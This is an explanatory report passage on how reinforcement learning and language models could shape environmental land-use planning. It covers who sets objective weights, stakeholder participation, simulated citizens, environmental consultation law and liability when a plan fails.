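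Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with enough of this penalty, a higher penalised score guarantees an improvement in the true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the original correlation between proxy and goal is stronger. In their experiments, this kind of penalty led to better true results in every environment. But a planner can't measure the correlation directly, because the score doesn't fully capture the true goal. The penalty also favours the status quo, and if current practice is to clear forest, a good plan may have to depart far from it. Staying close to past behaviour also doesn't protect a forest from fire.

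Of these safeguards, only staged trials can reveal how people respond. A government could offer a tree-planting subsidy in 20 districts chosen at random from 40, then compare the two groups. If landowners plant an average of 1,000 hectares in the districts with the subsidy and 900 in the others, the subsidy caused only 100 of the 1,000 hectares. Satellite images of native forest in both groups would show whether the new trees had replaced it. Where random trials are too expensive or impractical, Xu and colleagues recommend statistical methods that try to separate a decision's effect from everything else that changed.

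The government could also use the trial results to correct the model, as the full version of Project Resilience's method requires. But trials are slow and can miss leakage, the displacement of farming to other places. If farming moves from the subsidised districts into the comparison districts, the difference between the groups will overstate the benefit, and if it moves abroad, neither group will show the move. A five-year trial can measure how many trees owners plant and how many survive their first summers, but not whether the carbon will still be there after 40 years. That would depend on fires and felling long after the government had to decide whether to extend the scheme.

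## Who sets the objectives and who answers for the plan

Small research teams wrote the score for most of the systems in the earlier sections. For the Lake Malawi plan, a single author chose the crop value that shifted the plan from buildings to crops. This does little harm in a prototype, but if a government carried out such a plan, the choice would affect people's land and income, and they would have good reason to ask who made it.

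### Choices that move to the designer

*Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* considers what would change if governments used RL to make environmental decisions. Drawing on the social theorist Steven Lukes, it distinguishes three forms of power and links each to a part of an RL system:

- **Decision-making power** is the ability to get other people to comply. In RL, whoever defines the reward has it, because the reward can put one group's interests ahead of another's.
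- **Agenda-setting power** is control over the context in which others decide. Whoever determines what kinds of reward and simulator are possible has this power.
- **World-making power** is influence over what people take for granted. It comes with defining what the agent can observe and do.

For a fishery, a designer has to decide what the agent can observe and do, whereas in chess the rules settle this. An agent that observes one fish stock and sets a yearly quota will recommend something different from an agent that observes the wider ecosystem, or one that can close parts of the sea for part of the year. If the agent can only set quotas, a minister may still have the final say over the quota, but temporary closures won't be among the options.

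This can happen without anyone intending it. Project Resilience's designers held primary forest fixed, so an official choosing from the plans on the Pareto front will find none that protects a forest from clearing.

Powerful people defined environmental problems in their own favour long before RL, but *Power and accountability* gives two reasons to expect RL to make this worse. A trained network is harder to question than a simple model, and private companies supply much of the data and software. A company whose system chooses between carbon taxes and subsidies has a financial interest in which options the system includes. Elected officials could make the final decision but still let others define the problem. Conservation scientists quoted in the University of Cambridge's *To save nature, AI needs our help* also warn that AI could concentrate power, because the computers and skills it needs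 are more common in the Global North.

This argument is based on incentives, and the paper describes no case of a company slanting an environmental RL system. Writing objectives down also has an advantage. Chile's officials never had to state how much native forest they would give up for a hectare of plantation. An optimiser's designer has to choose such a number, and critics can dispute it if somebody publishes it.

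### One weight, from the code to the field

Suppose a region scores plans by the carbon saved, in tC/ha, minus a weight times the percentage of cropland lost. Plan A saves 6 tC/ha and converts 5% of the cropland, while plan B saves 15 tC/ha and converts 20%. At a weight of 0.5, plan B scores higher, 5 to 3.5. At 0.7, plan A scores higher, 2.5 to 1. The choice between these weights therefore determines whether farmers lose 5% or 20% of their cropland.

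The designer may have picked a weight of 0.5 because the training ran smoothly with it. The official receives a map and two totals. Unless someone runs the program with other weights, the official cannot know that a plan with a quarter as much crop loss scored almost as well. The farmer receives an offer of a planting grant or a notice that the zoning has changed.

| Person | Can they see the weight? | Can they contest it? | Can they reverse it? |
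|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Yes, in the code | Yes, by editing it | Yes, by running the search again |
| Official | Only if the designer reports it | Yes, by asking for plans at other weights | Yes, until planting starts |
| Farmer | Only if the government publishes it | In a consultation or in court, with expert help | Rarely; a farmer can refuse a grant but not a zoning rule |

The farmer can easily raise a factual error, such as a wrong boundary or soil type. If the map is correct, the real objection is to the weight of 0.5, which the notice is unlikely to mention. An objective that the designer left out is even harder to spot. For example, the basic version of Project Resilience had no crop objective, which is the same as giving crops a weight of zero.

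Publishing the code would help, but it would not be enough. RL systems can cost a lot to train, so *Power and accountability* also asks developers to document their tuning and training. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) recommends public support to help communities and civil society get independent AI expertise. A farmers' union could then have its own analyst rerun the search at 0.7 and bring plan A to the hearing. This has to happen early, because once the trees have grown for ten years, returning to crops means felling them and losing the carbon.

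### Experts, officials or the people affected

Experts could set the weight between carbon and cropland before the search begins. They know what range is plausible, and if they publish the weight before anyone has seen a map, nobody can accuse them of choosing it to spare a particular district. But expertise can't establish how many tonnes of carbon a percentage point of cropland is worth.

Experts can find out which differences in weight change the outcome. In CAPTAIN's restoration study, a small weight on species achieved almost as much for them as a large one, so a public choice between 0.1 and 0.4 would have made little difference to species, though it would still have affected carbon. In the example above, a public argument over the weight matters only if some people want it below 0.6 and others want it above.

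Officials could instead choose from a Pareto front. They can compare plan A (6 tC/ha and 5%) with plan B (15 tC/ha and 20%) directly, without naming a weight, but their choice still implies one. An official who prefers B to A values a percentage point of cropland at less than 0.6 tC/ha, and could publish that figure with the decision. There is little evidence on how officials choose in practice. Young and colleagues built a tool for browsing plans, and Biswas and colleagues intend to run user studies, but neither team reports results with officials.

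A front also leaves out plans that are good in ways nobody told the program to measure. Take two more invented plans:

| Plan | Carbon saved (tC/ha) | Cropland lost | Households that lose their farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 12.0 | 10.0% | 400 |
| R | 11.7 | 10.2% | 50 |

If the program optimizes only carbon and cropland, Q dominates R, and the official never sees R, even though it would spare 350 households for a very small loss. Adding the last column to a finished front doesn't restore R.

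One remedy is modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), which searches for plans that score close to the optimum but differ from it in other respects. With a tolerance of 5% on both measures, R would qualify. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) combines MGA with multi-criteria decision analysis, a structured way to ask people for their objectives and preferences. The stakeholders' objectives guide the search for different plans, and their preferences then rank the results, so someone still has to say that lost farms matter. The study found the ranking especially valuable because it reduced a very large set of plans to those relevant to the decision. Some components, including a data centre, had comparatively little influence on the stakeholders' main objectives, so people could have spent less time debating them.

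The people affected are the most likely to say so. They rarely have a number such as 0.6 in mind, so analysts ask easier questions. In swing weighting, a standard technique, each person rates how much it matters to move from the worst outcome to the best on each objective. Suppose that the possible plans save between 0 and 20 tC/ha of carbon and cause crop losses of between 0 and 40%. A farmer gives 100 points to avoiding the full crop loss and 50 to the full carbon saving. Avoiding one percentage point of crop loss is then worth 2.5 points, and so is saving one tonne of carbon per hectare, so the weight on crop loss relative to carbon is 1. A climate official who gives 40 points to crops and 100 to carbon has a weight of 0.2.

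The farmer's weight selects plan A, and the official's selects plan B. The two plans tie at the average weight, 0.6, so the next person to join the meeting would decide the outcome. The choice of participants therefore matters as much as the method. Xu and colleagues conclude from their workshop that projects need to determine which stakeholders or rights holders make which decisions, and what information each needs. It is important to distinguish rights holders, such as a community with a legal claim to the land, from stakeholders, such as a company that buys carbon credits.

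*Power and accountability* recommends involving people before the objectives are weighted, through focus groups, interviews, surveys and mapping sessions that help define the problem. Participants might also question whether the decision needs AI. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* includes necessity and proportionality among its seven principles, along with meaningful consent.

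All this takes time and money. According to several case studies at the workshop, the AI model is only 10% of the work of bringing AI into conservation management, and participants struggled to agree on who is responsible for the other 90%. A research grant that pays for the model may not pay for a year of village meetings. But for a plan that moves a fifth of a region's cropland, the meetings seem more useful than a better algorithm. A reasonable division of labour would be for residents to name the objectives, experts to check the ranges and the arithmetic, and officials to choose among the resulting plans.

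### Language models that write the objective

Researchers have begun to use language models to turn what people want into something a program can maximise. *VORTEX* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes an extra reward for an existing solver, then revises it using a comparison of the results. In one example, the request is for "slightly higher coverage" of a demographic group while keeping the total reward high. In the land-use case, an official might ask for slightly less crop loss and plenty of carbon. The language model would then turn "slightly" into a number, and neither the official nor the designer would have chosen the 0.5.

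In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a language model reads a description of the goal and labels which outcomes fit it better, and a method called EARS builds a reward from these labels. This reward matched the intended one better than a reward written directly by a language model in nearly all the tests, with one exception in a traffic simulation. The researchers could measure this because they had derived the descriptions from a reward they already knew, but a region debating how to use its farmland has no known reward to check against.

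Other teams let the language model define the whole problem. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn a plain-language description into a list of decisions, objectives and uncertainties. The model then wrote versions for different stakeholders, merged them and produced a simulator in Python. The team tested this on two hypothetical problems with no real stakeholders.

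In the first problem, a town profits from activities that pollute a lake, and too much pollution ruins the lake for good. The researchers gave the model only the names of two perspectives, "local community" and "environmental regulator". The model defined the community as industry and agriculture seeking economic benefits from polluting. This follows the original description, but it does not separately represent residents who want to swim or fish in the lake. In the run the paper describes in detail, the researchers accepted this definition unchanged. The options the model listed for the regulator also included capping emissions, taxing them and removing pollution, but the reported simulations vary only the removal.

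The second problem, about a wind-power producer, used a short description like those people would usually give. In four runs, the model never identified the correct objective function at the first attempt, and the opening step needed 4.5 corrections on average. A newer model might not have done better, because the description left out the penalty for delivering too little power. Pei and colleagues could supply the missing parts because they had written a full version beforehand. They recommend the method for a first draft that people then check. It could also be useful for listing groups that a planner has forgotten to invite.

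A third study gives the language model a role in the optimisation itself. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, worked with Ethiopia's health ministry and its public health institute on which health posts to upgrade. This is not land-use planning, but it also asks where a government should act on a limited budget. A greedy algorithm first picks sites that bring the most people within two hours' walk of care. A language model then reads advice in plain language and shifts the number of sites between districts, and the algorithm chooses new sites to match. The final plan is certain to cover at least this share of what the best plan would:

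1 − e^(−αβ)

α is the share of sites for which the algorithm may overrule the language model. It does so when the best site in the model's districts would add less than a fraction β of the people that the best site anywhere would add. The guarantee is 63% when α and β are both 1, and falls to 39% when α is 0.5 and β stays at 1. Ethiopian officials could set both numbers to put a clear limit on how much they delegate.

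The tests provide less evidence about human advice. In the comparison of two kinds of feedback, α is 0, so the guarantee is 0% and any plan satisfies it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all 20 pieces of "expert" advice and the function that scored how well the plans followed them, while a related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the allocations. Coverage fell as the plans followed the advice more closely. Trabelsi and colleagues justify this loss by the extra knowledge that a human expert provides, but none of the advice in this comparison came from one.

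The most complete form of delegation replaces the public with simulated residents. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes earlier work by Zhou and colleagues in which simulated residents with different daily needs discuss and allocate land. This would cost far less than a year of meetings, but simulated people agree with each other too much. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options in 4% to 8% of cases, while two simulated people with the same profile, run on GPT-6-sol, did so in 46% to 47%.

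*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports a related problem in three US surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among simulated people as among real ones. Common fixes, such as asking for more diversity, mostly made the answers more random. The team's method reduced the error, but the remaining error was still larger than the difference between two human samples. A planner who asked simulated farmers for their weights would probably see a consensus that real farmers don't share. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) cites a warning that such simulations can create an illusion of human involvement while silencing the real stakeholders. According to its subtitle, participation may drive overtrust, so involving people in building the agents may not be enough of a safeguard.

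Language models can also answer real residents' questions about a plan. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) reports on a street project in Lausanne, Switzerland, where participants could question two characters run on GPT-4o. The researchers wrote the characters' facts and suggested answers from the city's planning documents. The suggested answers acknowledged a concern and then argued for the project, and some attributed objections to habit. Some participants thought the characters favoured the project, and these instructions gave some support to that view. Because all the information is in one fixed text, an auditor can at least read it and find the slant.

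### Consultation, consent and the EU's AI Act

Existing law gives people a say in many plans, including those made with a computer's help. Article 7 of the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty whose parties include the EU and the United Kingdom, requires governments to let the public take part in preparing plans that relate to the environment. Participation must start early, while all options are open, and the authority must take due account of its outcome. This is a good argument for consulting people before an optimisation search, because the search discards options according to its objectives.

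The EU's directive on strategic environmental assessment (2001/42/EC) adds duties for many farming, forestry and land-use plans that set the terms for later development permits. The authority must assess the likely environmental effects of the plan and of reasonable alternatives, consult the public on the draft, and explain afterwards why it chose the adopted plan over the alternatives. Plans from a Pareto front would be obvious alternatives to present. However, the directive defines reasonable alternatives in light of the plan's objectives, so an authority that never made farm livelihoods an objective might leave plan R out of its report as well.

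Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to consult them in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent to projects that affect their lands. The declaration is not a treaty, so its force depends on national law, and lawyers disagree about whether the consent provision amounts to a veto. If it does, the program would need to treat consent as a constraint rather than a weight, and keep the land out of the plan unless the people agree.

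The EU's AI Act places strict duties, including risk management and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, as adopted in 2024, lists such systems in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Land-use planning is not one of them, so a program that recommends where to replace farms with forest would not normally count as high-risk, even if a government used it for a whole country. The planning authority would still have to consult and to assess alternatives.

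### Who is liable when a plan fails

If a fish stock collapsed after a government followed an RL agent's quotas, fishing crews suing the developer for negligence would have to show that the collapse was a foreseeable result of careless work. *Power and accountability* raises the concern that they would fail. RL software changes as it interacts with its surroundings, so the developer could blame outside influences and call the collapse unforeseeable.

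That defence looks weaker for the systems in this field so far. Their developers train a decision rule in a simulator and then leave it fixed, so they can test it on rare situations before anyone relies on it. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues reported such a flaw in an agent that fished heavily at some of the smallest stock sizes. A developer who sold a similar agent without checking for that flaw could hardly claim to be surprised by it.

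Accountability is also hard to assign in practice because so many people contribute to a plan. One team supplies the carbon map, another the simulator and a third the reward, and an official approves the result. *Expert Assessment* (2025) lists this spreading of accountability among AI's structural risks to the environment. Xu and colleagues insist that AI should assist human experts and not replace them, and the English planning prototype applies this principle by requiring an officer to approve every assessment. Approval makes one person answerable, but it is a weak safeguard if that person saw only one plan and never learned how its objectives were weighted.

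*Power and accountability* recommends that developers work with environmental lawyers and borrow methods for auditing algorithms from other fields. An auditor examining the 0.5 weight on cropland would need to know who chose it and when, which other values they tried, and how much cropland each would have taken. The team can record this in minutes while running the search, but it may be impossible to reconstruct years later, after the developers have moved on and the software has changed.
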